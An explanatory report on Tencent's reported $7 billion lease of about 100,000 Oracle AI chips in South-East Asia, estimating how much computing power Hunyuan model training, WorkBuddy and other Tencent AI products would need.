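# Why Tencent sought 100,000 Oracle AI chips outside China in 2026

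## What Tencent agreed to rent from Oracle

In 2026 Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced AI chips from the American software and cloud company Oracle for about $7 billion over five years, according to the Financial Times. AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, and the best-known ones come from the American company Nvidia. The rented chips would have stayed in Oracle data centres in South-East Asia, and Tencent would have used them over a network. In early November the newspaper reported that Oracle had cancelled the contract under pressure from the Trump administration. Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) relayed that report. Neither company has confirmed the lease.

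Tencent is based in Shenzhen and owns Weixin, the messaging app called WeChat outside mainland China. The app has about 1.4 billion users, who also order food and book services in it. Cao's *Tech war* described Tencent as the world's largest video-game business by revenue, with a cloud arm that ranked fourth among AI cloud providers in mainland China. Tencent's advertising revenue grew 22% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *腾讯Q2自由现金流转负138亿元，AI算力预付款成主因* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Total revenue for the quarter was 204.8 billion yuan, or roughly $31 billion. Tencent also develops the Hunyuan family of AI models. It can use computing power to build models, run AI features in its apps, and resell to cloud customers.

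Oracle made its name in database software and now also rents out computing power. It buys AI chips, installs them in data centres and signs customers to contracts that last for years. Its largest known customer is OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. *OpenAI, Oracle sign $300 billion computing deal, WSJ reports* (Babu, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI signed for $300 billion of computing power over roughly five years. Reuters' *Oracle to buy $40 billion of Nvidia chips* (2025) puts the cost of the chips for one OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, at around $40 billion. The Tencent lease was much smaller, at about $1.4 billion a year compared with OpenAI's $60 billion. Oracle still had reason to want it, because Tencent was offering a lot of cash early and Oracle pays for its expansion partly with borrowed money. *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US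 pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) gives the interest in a recent $20 billion funding round as up to 8.65%.

### The reported terms

Most of what is public about the terms comes from one Financial Times article by Zijing Wu, published on 30 September in the United States and 1 October in Asia. According to the fullest retelling, Dina (2026), *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal*, Tencent had signed a five-year lease for about 100,000 advanced chips of a kind it could not get in China, spread over several Oracle data centres in South-East Asia. The contract was worth about $7 billion, and Tencent was paying about 30% of it upfront. Patrizio (2026), in *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*, calculated that payment at roughly $2.1 billion, which leaves about $4.9 billion for the rest of the term.

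Dina called the Oracle deal Tencent's largest overseas lease with a US cloud provider. The Thai news service RYT9 (2026), in its report of 1 October, called it Tencent's largest overseas lease with anyone. The difference probably matters little. Wccftech, citing another Financial Times report, described an earlier arrangement in which Tencent rented chips through the Japanese company Datasection under contracts worth a little over $1.2 billion. Datasection had about 15,000 of those chips, and Tencent could use a large part of them. Even if Tencent had taken them all, the Oracle lease would have covered more than six times as many chips.

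According to RYT9, the October article relied on two people familiar with the matter. The news agency Reuters relayed the story in *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from Oracle to accelerate AI push* (2026) but said it could not immediately verify it. Reuters said the same about the report of the cancellation a month later, when Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not answer its questions. Dozens of articles repeat the figures, but they are not separate confirmations. The figures are also approximate, and "about" 100,000 chips and an "estimated" $7 billion could each be off by a tenth without anyone having misreported them.

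### When Tencent signed, and whether it did

The report dates from October, but Tencent signed the lease earlier. Dina says only that it signed "this year". According to RYT9, the Financial Times linked the lease to Tencent's second-quarter free cash flow, the cash left over from operations after capital spending and a few other deductions. If that link is right, Tencent had paid Oracle something by the end of June and had presumably signed by then. Tencent's own disclosures are consistent with this but don't prove it. The company reported large prepayments for computing power in that quarter, about 51.4 billion yuan by 虎嗅网's calculation, but gave no details of the contracts behind them. The Oracle payment, at around 14 billion yuan, could be part of that total, which would leave most of it for other suppliers.

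Some later accounts describe the lease as only a proposal. EconoTimes' *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* describes a plan that would have given Tencent access to "as many as" 100,000 chips. Business Standard also used "proposed" in its subheading, but the Reuters text below it describes a contract that Tencent had signed. The newspaper notes that its staff may have reworked the headline, so an editor could easily have added "proposed". A signed contract is more likely, since a customer does not normally pay 30% of the price for a proposal. It is unclear how far delivery had got. The phrase "as many as" may mean that Oracle was to supply the chips in stages, and few or none may have been running for Tencent when the lease ended.

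### Which chips

Neither Tencent nor Oracle has named the chip Tencent agreed to rent, as both Patrizio and Downing (2026), in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, stressed. Oracle offers its customers chips from Nvidia and from Nvidia's American rival AMD. The Taiwanese news outlet 三立新聞網, in *砸鍋賣鐵也要拚AI！騰訊簽史上最大約租雲端算力 鉅額財務壓力也沒在怕*, called them Nvidia chips. That is probably right, given Nvidia's large market share, but it looks like an assumption.

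Two hints about the chips' generation conflict. The Datasection chips Tencent had already rented abroad were B200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which went on sale after the H100 and H200, and Tencent might well have wanted more of them. The price suggests older chips, because Downing's article estimated it at 43% below the standard hourly rate for an H100, a chip from 2022. Large customers who commit for five years and pay a third of the bill in advance do get discounts, so the price does not rule out newer chips, but it makes a lease of only the latest ones less likely. A mixture is also possible, since the chips were in several data centres.

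### What the chips do

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input. It reads and writes text in tokens. A token is often a whole word, but a rarer word is split into several tokens.

Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters. The model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the parameters according to how well the model did. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer users or carry out work for them. A company pays for a training run as one enormous job with an end date, but it pays for inference for as long as the product is in use, and that cost rises with every user and every extra token the product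 reads or writes.

In both cases the chip mostly multiplies and adds. Producing one token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, one multiplication and one addition. The chip that is fastest at arithmetic is often not the best one for inference, because it has to fetch the parameters from memory before it can use them.

A model with 20 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, fills 40 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 can read about 4.8 terabytes a second from its memory, so if the model uses every parameter for every token, reading them all once takes about 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is 40 billion operations, which takes 0.04 milliseconds at the H200's top speed of about 989 trillion a second. A chip serving one user would therefore spend more than 99% of its time waiting for memory. Operators reduce this waiting by serving many users together,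 so that a single reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. With this model, it takes about 200 simultaneous users before arithmetic becomes the limit. But each user also needs some memory for the conversation so far, and an H200 has 141 gigabytes in all. Memory size and memory bandwidth (the speed at which the chip can read its memory) therefore largely determine how many people one chip can serve.

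Links between chips matter most in training. When thousands of chips train one model, each typically processes its own share of the text and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then have to combine their results before the next step. For the same 20-billion-parameter model, these changes take up 40 gigabytes, which a network link of 400 gigabits a second, a common speed in AI data centres, carries in 0.8 seconds. Engineers can hide part of that delay by having the chips do other work during the transfer, but with slow links most of the delay remains and expensive chips sit idle. Large models also depend on fast links because they do not fit on one chip. A model of 400 billion parameters at two bytes each needs at least six H200s just to hold it, and those six exchange data constantly.

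The reported terms refer to "several data centres", so Tencent may have been getting either one machine of 100,000 chips or four or five smaller ones. Oracle has announced clusters of up to 800,000 Nvidia chips, using a design that it first installed at Abilene. *OCI redefines top-level AI performance with Zettascale10 and Acceleron* (Zeichick, 2025) describes that design as spanning multiple data centres. The accounts of the Tencent lease do not suggest that Oracle would have linked the sites in South-East Asia, which may have been in different cities or countries. Whether the sites were linked would make little difference to inference, but it would affect how large a single training run could be.

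### The H200 as a yardstick

US export rules need a single number for the power of a chip, and the one they use is total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H200 at 16 bits:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The multiplication by bit length keeps the measure fair between different kinds of arithmetic. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, and the H200 manages about 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, twice its 16-bit speed. Multiplied by 8 that is again about 15,800. (Nvidia's sales material also quotes speeds about twice as high for calculations that skip over zeros. The export rules count the lower figures.)

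TPP does not take memory into account. The older H100 does arithmetic as fast as the H200, so it has the same TPP, but it reads its memory at about 3.35 terabytes a second, 30% slower than the H200. In the one-user example above, it would also produce tokens 30% more slowly.

The chip model is unknown, so the calculations in the following sections assume the lease was for 100,000 H200s. The table uses the manufacturers' peak speeds to show how far off that assumption would be for each of four candidate chips. The last two columns are calculations.

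| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | TPP | 100,000 chips, in H200-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 15,800 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 15,800 | 100,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 5.3 | 20,900 | 132,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 8 | 36,000 | 228,000 |

Any large error in the H200 figure would be an underestimate. If Tencent was renting H100s, the figure is right for arithmetic and somewhat too high for memory. If it was renting B200s, the figure is less than half of the deal's computing power. At their theoretical peak, 100,000 H200s could perform about 10²⁰ operations a second, though real workloads reach only a fraction of that.

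### What Tencent wanted the chips for

Tencent's executives have said that new computing capacity would go first to training larger Hunyuan models and then to running them, and that Tencent Cloud could later rent out any surplus. Both Dina and Patrizio reported this alongside the Oracle deal, but Patrizio described the plan as applying to newly acquired capacity in general, and Tencent has never publicly tied it to Oracle. 虎嗅网 reported similar uses for the second-quarter prepayments, listing Hunyuan, AI in Weixin, and outside customers of Tencent Cloud. These statements cover all of Tencent's possible needs, so they are a weak guide to this particular contract. Determining which of those needs 100,000 Oracle chips would have served, and why Tencent went abroad for them, requires evidence on its models, products, spending and access to chips.

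## Computing power for training larger Hunyuan models

In a call with analysts after the second-quarter results on 12 August 2026, Tencent's executives said they would use new computing power first for training, then for inference, and then for rental. According to *二季度资本开支翻倍增长，马化腾称要构建“全新的腾讯”* (郑, 2026), they wanted to train the bigger models over the next few months, and the inference was for WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI agent for office work. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the company could already resell computing orders from a few months earlier at a profit of more than 30%.

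Tencent clearly wanted more training capacity that summer, but the executives were talking about a few months, and the Oracle lease was to run for five years. 舒 (2026), in *腾讯528亿算力账*, suggests that they kept returning to the rental option partly to calm investors, since free cash flow had just turned negative. Tencent also didn't follow the order strictly. In the third quarter, while it was still working on Hy4, it gave more chips to cloud customers, according to its Chinese-language results (腾讯, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布*, 2026).

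### The models up to Hy4

Recent Hunyuan models are mixtures of experts, in which most of the parameters sit in blocks called experts and the model uses only a few experts for each token. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, the first version of Hy4, has 78 layers, according to its model card. Of these, 77 contain 256 experts each, plus one that every token uses. In each of those layers, a token passes through eight of the 256. The model therefore needs enough memory for 770 billion parameters but does only as much arithmetic per token as a model with 49 billion.

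| Model | Release | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 2.0 | December 2025 | 406 | 32 |
| Hy3 preview | April 2026 | 295 | 21 |
| Hy3 | July 2026 | 295 | 21 |
| Hy4 preview | August 2026 | 770 | 49 |
| Hy4 | November 2026 | 770 | 49 |

Dataconomy (2025) gives the figures for Hunyuan 2.0. Willison's *Introducing Hy4 Preview* (2026) gives those for Hy3 and Hy4 preview, and TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) gives those for the finished Hy4. In mid-November Tencent also released Hy4 flash, a cheaper model with 224 billion total parameters.

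*Tencent releases Hy3-preview*, by Chow, points out that Hy3 was smaller than the model before it, while other companies were building models with trillions of parameters. Tencent probably chose a smaller model because it was starting again. It had set up separate departments for language models and multimodal models in May 2025, according to IMD, a Swiss business school. It then put Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, in charge of Hunyuan. The team rebuilt its systems for pre-training (the first and longest stage of training, on general text) and for reinforcement learning in February 2026, according to 字母榜's *姚顺雨拒绝想太久* (2026). A team with untested training software would sensibly try it first on a model that costs less to train.

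Hy4 preview came four months after Hy3 preview and had more than twice as many active parameters. By then Tencent had a new foundation-model department, and Hy4 preview was the department's first new model, according to 字母榜's *Hy4Preview，更“姚顺雨”了* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026) describes a restructuring of Tencent's data and computing units and aggressive recruitment of researchers. Researchers need chips for their experiments, so the hiring added to demand even before work began on a larger model.

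### How good Hy4 is

Hy4 preview did best on tests of practical computer work. It scored 85.4 on Terminal Bench 2.1, where a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. 字母榜 ranked that score first among open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and third overall. Hy4 preview also led the open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software written in several programming languages.

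Tencent's own comparisons with Chinese rivals were closer. It had 163 of its experts judge answers to 203 engineering tasks without knowing which model wrote them. Hy4 preview averaged 2.99, compared with 2.94 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and 2.92 for Zhipu's GLM 5.3. Against GLM, it won about 95 tasks and lost 82. Tossing a coin for each of those tasks would produce a gap at least that wide about a third of the time, so the test doesn't reliably show which of the two models is better.

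Tencent asked 213 finance professionals to judge the finished Hy4 against other models on 579 tasks. Hy4 scored 3.04, just ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 2.97, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both scored 2.68. The subject favoured Hy4, because Tencent had trained it on tens of thousands of financial tasks.

Less evidence is available for comparing Hy4 with American models. In a blind test with 85 Tencent employees, Hy4 flash scored 2.79 out of 4 for satisfaction and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.81, 字母榜 reported. Haiku models are Anthropic's small, cheap ones, so the result doesn't show how far Hy4 is behind the strongest American models.

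Tencent also reported that on 6 November Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, which ranks models working as agents. An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Tencent highlighted Hy4's results on task success, user satisfaction and steerability, which is presumably how well the agent takes instructions and corrections while it works. A WorkBuddy customer would care more about these results than about exam scores, but they depend on which people take part and what they ask for. Hy4 could also rank much lower when models from other countries are included.

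The most critical account, 虎嗅's *Hy4，很好，很腾讯* (2026), found that the preview version had improved greatly at using tools and writing software but much less at mathematics and pure reasoning. It also noted how much of the design came from DeepSeek and Zhipu, which Tencent acknowledges in the model card. Borrowing a proven design takes fewer chips because another company has already run many of the experiments. A team that wanted to overtake DeepSeek would have to run more experiments of its own.

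### One training run

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. On top of the usual two operations per active parameter, the training program needs about four more to work out how to change that parameter. This gives a standard rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Tencent has published Hy4's active parameters but not the number of tokens in its training text. The calculation here assumes 40 trillion, a plausible amount for a model of this size in 2026:

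6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

At 40% of their peak speed, a reasonable rate for a well-run job, 100,000 H200s would deliver about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day and finish in three and a half days. At 20%, which is possible because experts on different chips have to exchange a lot of data, they would take a week.

This training run is far too small to explain the lease. About 3,800 H200s could complete it in three months, and 100,000 could repeat it more than 500 times in five years. Tencent trained perhaps two new models of any size in 2026. The conclusion would hold even if the assumed 40 trillion tokens were off by a factor of three.

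### Larger models

Tencent plans a much larger model, which would need more computing power to train. On 21 November 2026 the Hunyuan team answered questions on Reddit, and one developer asked why Hunyuan was still at around 700 billion parameters when ByteDance and Kimi were moving towards three or even five trillion. According to 董 (2026), in *姚顺雨在混元的取舍*, the team replied that a well-made smaller model can beat a larger one, costs less and teaches its developers more, but promised that the next generation would be significantly larger. 董 could not tell whether Hy4's size was a choice or the result of having too few chips, and it may have been both.

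The table shows how much computing power it would take to train models of the sizes in the developer's question. The figures are based on guesses that the share of active parameters stays the same as in Hy4 and that the amount of training text grows with the model. Developers often activate a smaller share of the parameters in larger models, so the two larger figures may be too high.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Operations | Days on 100,000 H200s |
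|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 49 | 40 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 |
| 3 trillion parameters | 191 | 60 | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| 5 trillion parameters | 318 | 100 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 56 |

The computing needed rises faster than a model's size because a larger model is also trained on more text. The largest model in the table has 6.5 times as many parameters as Hy4 and needs 16 times as much computing. Better methods would offset some of this increase. Lau expects computing efficiency to double every year, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). If he is right, in 2030 the same chips could train a model 16 times as demanding as Hy4 in the time they now take to train Hy4. Tencent's rivals are already building such models.

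### Experiments, reinforcement learning and failed runs

A training team also needs chips before the main run, because it chooses a design by training many smaller models. Hunyuan's researchers test the same change at several model sizes to see whether the benefit grows or disappears, and they used this method to decide how many experts should be active at once. Training a test model with 5 billion active parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes 1% as much computation as the assumed Hy4 run, so a hundred such tests take as much as the run itself.

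Some tests need larger models. Yao learned this late in his doctorate, 董 recounts. He had proposed ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, and he tried to train a 13-billion-parameter model on examples of it. The results were so poor that he doubted the idea. He later thought the model may have been too small. A researcher who draws that lesson will want to test promising ideas on large models, which requires many more chips.

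Tencent now also uses its models for some of this research. According to Tencent, Hy4 improved the pre-training software for smaller models of the same design. Such research needs chips to run both the model and the experiments it proposes.

Reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. Tencent gave Hy4 preview much more later-stage training than Hy3. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026) reported that the Hunyuan team is now investing heavily in large-scale reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts each task many times, and a single attempt at building a spreadsheet or repairing a large program can reach 100,000 tokens.

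Writing those tokens is slow because memory limits the speed, as in other inference. Suppose Hy4 makes 100 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each, or 10 trillion tokens in all. If the chips reach only 5% of their peak speed while writing, 100,000 H200s need 2.3 days to produce the attempts and another 0.9 days to train on them. The total of 3.2 days is almost as long as the pre-training run, which used four times as many tokens. The real time would be longer, because chips also sit idle while an agent waits for a web page to load or a program to finish.

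Synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, takes less computing power. Tencent (2025) said it was already using such data to improve Hunyuan in the second quarter of 2025. More recently, it trained Hy4 flash to imitate how the full Hy4 solves problems. On the same assumptions, Hy4 could write a trillion tokens in five or six hours on 100,000 H200s. The computing power needed becomes large only if the team discards most of the text and keeps the best, which is a common way to raise quality.

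Failures add to the computing power that training needs. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a group of 100,000 has a failure about every 26 minutes. Engineers save copies of the model during training and restart from the latest one after a failure. They may have to repeat much of the run if the model's errors suddenly start to grow, or if someone finds a fault in the data after weeks of training. Tencent does not publish how often this happens.

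Training a model of Hy4's size would occupy 100,000 H200s for about ten days, assuming that experiments use as much computing as the main run and including the reinforcement learning described above. Doubling that to allow for failures and repeats gives 20 days, so two such models a year would leave the chips free most of the time. For the five-trillion-parameter model, the main run would take 56 days. If the other work again takes about twice as long as the main run, the total is around 170 days, and two such models a year would keep the chips almost fully occupied. Training could therefore explain a lease of this size only if Tencent was planning models several times larger than Hy4 or far more reinforcement learning than this example assumes.

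### Chips in several places

These figures are for 100,000 chips working as one machine. Spreading them over several data centres would hurt pre-training most, because the chips have to combine their results after every training step.

If two sites trained Hy4 together and processed 60 million tokens in each step, 100,000 H200s would take about 0.45 seconds to do the arithmetic for one step. The changes to all 770 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would total 1.54 terabytes and take 7.7 seconds to send over a long-distance link of 1.6 terabits a second. The chips would be idle more than 90% of the time. Larger steps would reduce the waiting, but beyond a certain size the model learns less from each token. The sites could also train separately for hundreds of steps and then merge their results, usually with some loss of quality. Or Oracle could lay much faster links, as companies do between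 neighbouring data centres, at considerable cost.

Without such links, the largest single run would have to fit in one site. If Oracle had divided the chips evenly among five data centres, each would have had 20,000. A run of Hy4's size would take 17 days at one site, which is practical. The five-trillion-parameter model would take more than nine months on H200s, or about four months on B200s.

Reinforcement learning is much easier to split across sites than pre-training. Each site can keep a copy of the model, generate its own attempts and send the text to wherever the training happens. The only large transfer is the updated model coming back. Small experiments and synthetic data generation need almost no connection between sites. The plan to use several sites therefore suits these kinds of work better than one enormous pre-training run, although Tencent may have had little choice, since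 few data centres in South-East Asia could have taken 100,000 chips at once.

### What rivals train on

Companies rarely publish how many chips they use for training, so any comparison has to be indirect. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also rents computing power abroad, and accounted for nearly 75% of the 2025 sales of the British cloud company Nscale, as Dina reported. ChinaTechNews adds that both ByteDance and Alibaba use extensive data-centre capacity in South-East Asia. Alibaba also designs its own chips and is training its next Qwen model on them, according to a TechNode headline from November 2026. If ByteDance is really training models of three to five trillion parameters, it must have enough chips to give each one roughly 6 to 16 times as much computing as Hy4, on the assumptions above.

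The leading American laboratories have far more computing power. The chips for OpenAI's Abilene site cost around $40 billion by the 2025 estimate. Even at $100,000 each, that would buy 400,000 chips, four times as many as Tencent's lease. OpenAI has presumably added more since. Oracle's largest announced cluster is eight times the size of the lease.

Tencent therefore could not have matched OpenAI with the Oracle chips, but it could have trained models as large as those its Chinese rivals were planning. Its executives treated foreign chips as important for training. Yicai Global reported that when new US restrictions cut the supply in November, Lau said that training would suffer and that the next Hunyuan model might take longer.

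## Computing power for Tencent's AI products and cloud customers

Training models of Hy4's size would have left the Oracle chips free most of the time. Inference is a steadier load, because Tencent's products have to answer users every day. WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI agent for office work, uses the most computing power for inference. According to Tencent's third-quarter results, by early November 2026 it had more than 10 million daily users, who used more than 100 trillion tokens a day. Processing that many tokens would take roughly 23,000 to 117,000 H200s, depending mainly on how much of the text the chips have to process from scratch.

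### WorkBuddy's growth

WorkBuddy runs on the user's computer, where it breaks an instruction into steps and uses local files to complete the task. Tencent released it in China in March 2026, opened it to other countries in May and added a version for companies in June. TechNode's *Tencent launches WorkBuddy productivity AI agent for global users* (2026) reports that the international version takes instructions through apps such as Slack and Telegram.

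Sinolytics, a consultancy that follows the Chinese market, puts visits to the desktop program at 20.97 million in June, or about 700,000 a day. Even if every visit came from a different person, daily use had grown more than tenfold by November, though the November figure may also include phone users. Tencent pushed this growth by giving the product more computing power and more advertising, according to a Chinese report relayed in August by TechNode's *Tencent reportedly makes WorkBuddy a top strategic AI priority* (2026).

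When Hy4 reached WorkBuddy in November, many users used up their allowance on the first day and Tencent expanded capacity tenfold, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). The expansion presumably covered only Hy4 within WorkBuddy. Tencent added the capacity quickly, so it must have had spare chips or taken them from other work.

WorkBuddy is free for light users, and heavy users buy tokens as they need them. Some spend 40,000 yuan a month, about $6,000. Lau said in November that revenue over the previous seven days was running at an annual rate of more than $500 million. The columnist 卫夕指北 (2026) pointed out in *小微日活3000万* that those days fell around the launch of Hy4 and the end of a free offer. The figure is also gross revenue, from which Tencent has to pay other companies for some of WorkBuddy's models.

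$500 million a year spread over 100 trillion tokens a day is about 1.4 cents per million tokens. Hy4 preview's list price was 89 cents per million tokens read, according to the consultant Towson, about 65 times as much. Most of WorkBuddy's tokens must therefore be free to the user, heavily discounted or processed by much cheaper models.

### How many chips WorkBuddy needs

A hundred trillion tokens a day is about 1.16 billion a second. Suppose the average model in WorkBuddy has 20 billion active parameters, which is close to Hy3's 21 billion. At two operations per active parameter, the arithmetic is:

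(1.16 × 10⁹) × 2 × (20 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

An H200 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 396 trillion operations a second, so the work needs about 117,000 of them. Tencent has not published how many tokens each model handles, and the number of chips needed changes in proportion to the active parameters. The last column assumes the operator can avoid processing 80% of the tokens.

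| Model handling all the tokens | Active parameters (billions) | H200s, all tokens processed | H200s, 80% of tokens cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 flash | 12 | 70,000 | 14,000 |
| Assumed average | 20 | 117,000 | 23,000 |
| Hy4 | 49 | 287,000 | 57,000 |

The saving comes from caching. When a model reads a token, it calculates a set of numbers for that token in every layer and uses them to process later tokens. These numbers depend only on the token and the text before it, so if the next request begins with the same text, the operator can reuse the stored numbers instead of calculating them again.

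Caching matters a great deal for agents because a language model retains nothing between steps, so the software has to send it the whole history each time. For example, a task might start with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and run for 50 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens to the history. The model would process 10,000 tokens at the first step, 108,000 at the last, and 2.95 million in all. Only 108,000 of those are new, so a perfect cache would avoid about 96% of the processing. Real caches avoid less because operators delete stored numbers when memory runs short, and a change near the start of the history makes the stored numbers for everything after it unusable. Even so, 80% is a fairly cautious assumption.

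Tencent's 100 trillion probably includes cached tokens. The total works out at 10 million tokens per user per day, about as much text as 70 novels, and the average user is unlikely to give WorkBuddy that much new material every day. Three or four tasks like the one above would produce that number if Tencent counts the history every time the software sends it.

### Why writing tokens takes more chips

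A rate of 40% is reasonable for reading a request, because a chip can process thousands of its tokens at once, but too high for writing the response, because memory bandwidth limits the speed.

Serving many users together helps less with mixtures of experts such as Hy4, because different users' tokens go to different experts. With 100 users at once and eight of the 256 experts chosen at random for each token, each step uses about 96% of the experts, so the chips have to read almost the whole model. At one byte per parameter, Hy4 takes up 770 gigabytes. Eight H200s can read that in about 20 milliseconds and produce one token per user in that time, or 5,000 tokens a second in total. This uses only about 6% of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Serving more users at once would raise that share, but their stored histories have to fit in the same memory as the model.

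An estimate for WorkBuddy should therefore treat reading and writing separately. Suppose that 80% of the tokens come from the cache, the model reads 18% as new input at 40% of peak speed, and it writes 2% at 5% of peak speed. WorkBuddy would then need about 40,000 H200s, with about 21,000 for reading and 19,000 for writing, even though the model writes so few of the tokens.

People also use an office product mostly during office hours. If the busiest hour has twice the average load, Tencent needs 80,000 H200s to avoid making users wait. Many of them would be idle at night, so Tencent could use them then for reinforcement learning or for jobs that customers don't need immediately.

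Tencent may not have to provide all of these chips itself. Lau described WorkBuddy as the largest customer of almost every open Chinese model. Tencent can run such a model itself or pay the developer for each token, in which case the developer provides the chips. 卫夕指北 noted that Tencent has not said how much it uses each option.

Tencent's accounts allow a rough check. Its gross profit in the third quarter was 115.9 billion yuan, or 118 billion without the new AI products (Hunyuan, Yuanbao, Xiaowei, WorkBuddy and the coding tool CodeBuddy), according to 卫夕指北. Those products therefore cost about 2 billion yuan more to run than they earned. Judging by its annual rate in November, WorkBuddy earned less than a billion yuan in the quarter, so the total running cost was perhaps 3 billion yuan, or $450 million. That would pay for about 130,000 chips at the price of the Oracle lease, about $3,500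 per chip per quarter. The $450 million also has to cover the other products and payments to model developers, but use was lower in the third quarter than in November. The 287,000 in the table therefore looks far too high, while an estimate of 40,000 to 80,000 is easily consistent with the accounts.

### What Hy4 flash saves

Hy4 flash has about a quarter as many active parameters as Hy4, so it needs about a quarter of the arithmetic per token. At one byte per parameter, it fits on two H200s, while Hy4 needs six. The chips also read much less from memory at each step.

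IT168 reported that a task costs one twentieth as much with Hy4 flash as with Hy4 in Tencent's internal tests. The difference in size explains about a fourfold saving. The remaining factor of five could come from fewer tokens per task, better serving software, or pricing. 东方财富网's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线* (2026) describes the one-twentieth figure as the model's price, and Lau said that Tencent uses flash to attract customers and its stronger models to earn money. Tencent may therefore accept a thin margin on flash, so the real saving in chips is probably less than twentyfold.

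Cheaper tokens also encourage people to use more. Hy4 flash handled more than 50 trillion tokens on its first day. Its first-day use in WorkBuddy alone was ten times that of Hy4 preview. If a model needs a quarter of the arithmetic per token but handles ten times as many tokens, the total computation is two and a half times as large. But first-day figures include a lot of use by people trying the model out of curiosity, and some of the work would otherwise have gone to larger models.

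### Yuanbao, Xiaowei and advertising

Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, matters less to the company than it did at the start of the year. Lau said in November that it had been less successful than expected and that Tencent had sharply cut spending on it. Tencent's third-quarter results list WorkBuddy's daily user count among their highlights but give no such figure for Yuanbao. Yuanbao still needs chips, however. Image requests rose by more than 60% after Tencent added a new image model, and Tencent now sells Yuanbao's search function to other internet companies.

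Xiaowei, the assistant that Tencent is testing in Weixin, could gain many more users. Tencent began a small test in June and later made the assistant available in more than 30 places in the app. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026) reported that Tencent's public-relations director, Zhang Jun, gave the first user figure in November, 30 million a day. That is about 2% of the app's monthly users.

Xiaowei has been cheap to run so far because it uses a small model that can read images as well as text. According to *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026), Tencent's managers expect that opening Xiaowei to everyone would still cost less per quarter than Yuanbao did earlier in the year. Some of the computing could later move to users' phones.

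This could change as Xiaowei takes on harder tasks. Lau expects it to match Muse, Meta's much more capable assistant, within about 18 months. If 300 million people a day then used it for agent tasks, and each used a tenth as many tokens as a WorkBuddy user, the total would be 300 trillion tokens a day. If the model had 20 billion active parameters and 80% of the tokens were cached, reading alone would take about 70,000 H200s at WorkBuddy's higher chip utilization, and writing would require more. Tencent has a reason to pay for these chips because it plans to charge merchants when Xiaowei brings them orders.

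Advertising and recommendations use AI less visibly. Each time someone opens a video feed, models predict which videos and advertisements that person is likely to watch or click on. One prediction takes little arithmetic, but Tencent makes enormous numbers of them. Other models write advertisements or manage whole campaigns. AIM+, an automated campaign tool, handled about 30% of advertisers' spending in the first quarter of 2026, according to ciw.news' *Hy3 tops OpenRouter as Tencent's AI architecture starts to deliver*.

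This work has paid off more reliably than Tencent's newer AI products. Morningstar, the investment research company, credited a better advertising model and automated campaigns with lifting growth in advertising revenue to 21% in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, advertising revenue grew 19% to 43 billion yuan, but its gross margin had fallen from 57% to 52%. Tencent blamed the cost of running AI and of buying short dramas to show with the advertisements. The lower margin reduced gross profit by just under 2 billion yuan in the quarter, and the extra AI costs, before any savings elsewhere, were probably part of that sum.

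### What Tencent Cloud sells

Tencent Cloud sells AI computing in two main ways. In chip rental, a customer rents particular chips and decides what to run on them. In model-as-a-service, Tencent runs the model and usually charges by the token. Its model-as-a-service platform, TokenHub, offers Tencent's Hunyuan models and rivals' models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.

When Tencent rents out a chip, it earns the same however much the customer uses it. With model-as-a-service, Tencent can serve many customers from the same chips, so one can use capacity that another leaves idle. Tencent can earn more per chip this way, but it loses money if it gets too few requests.

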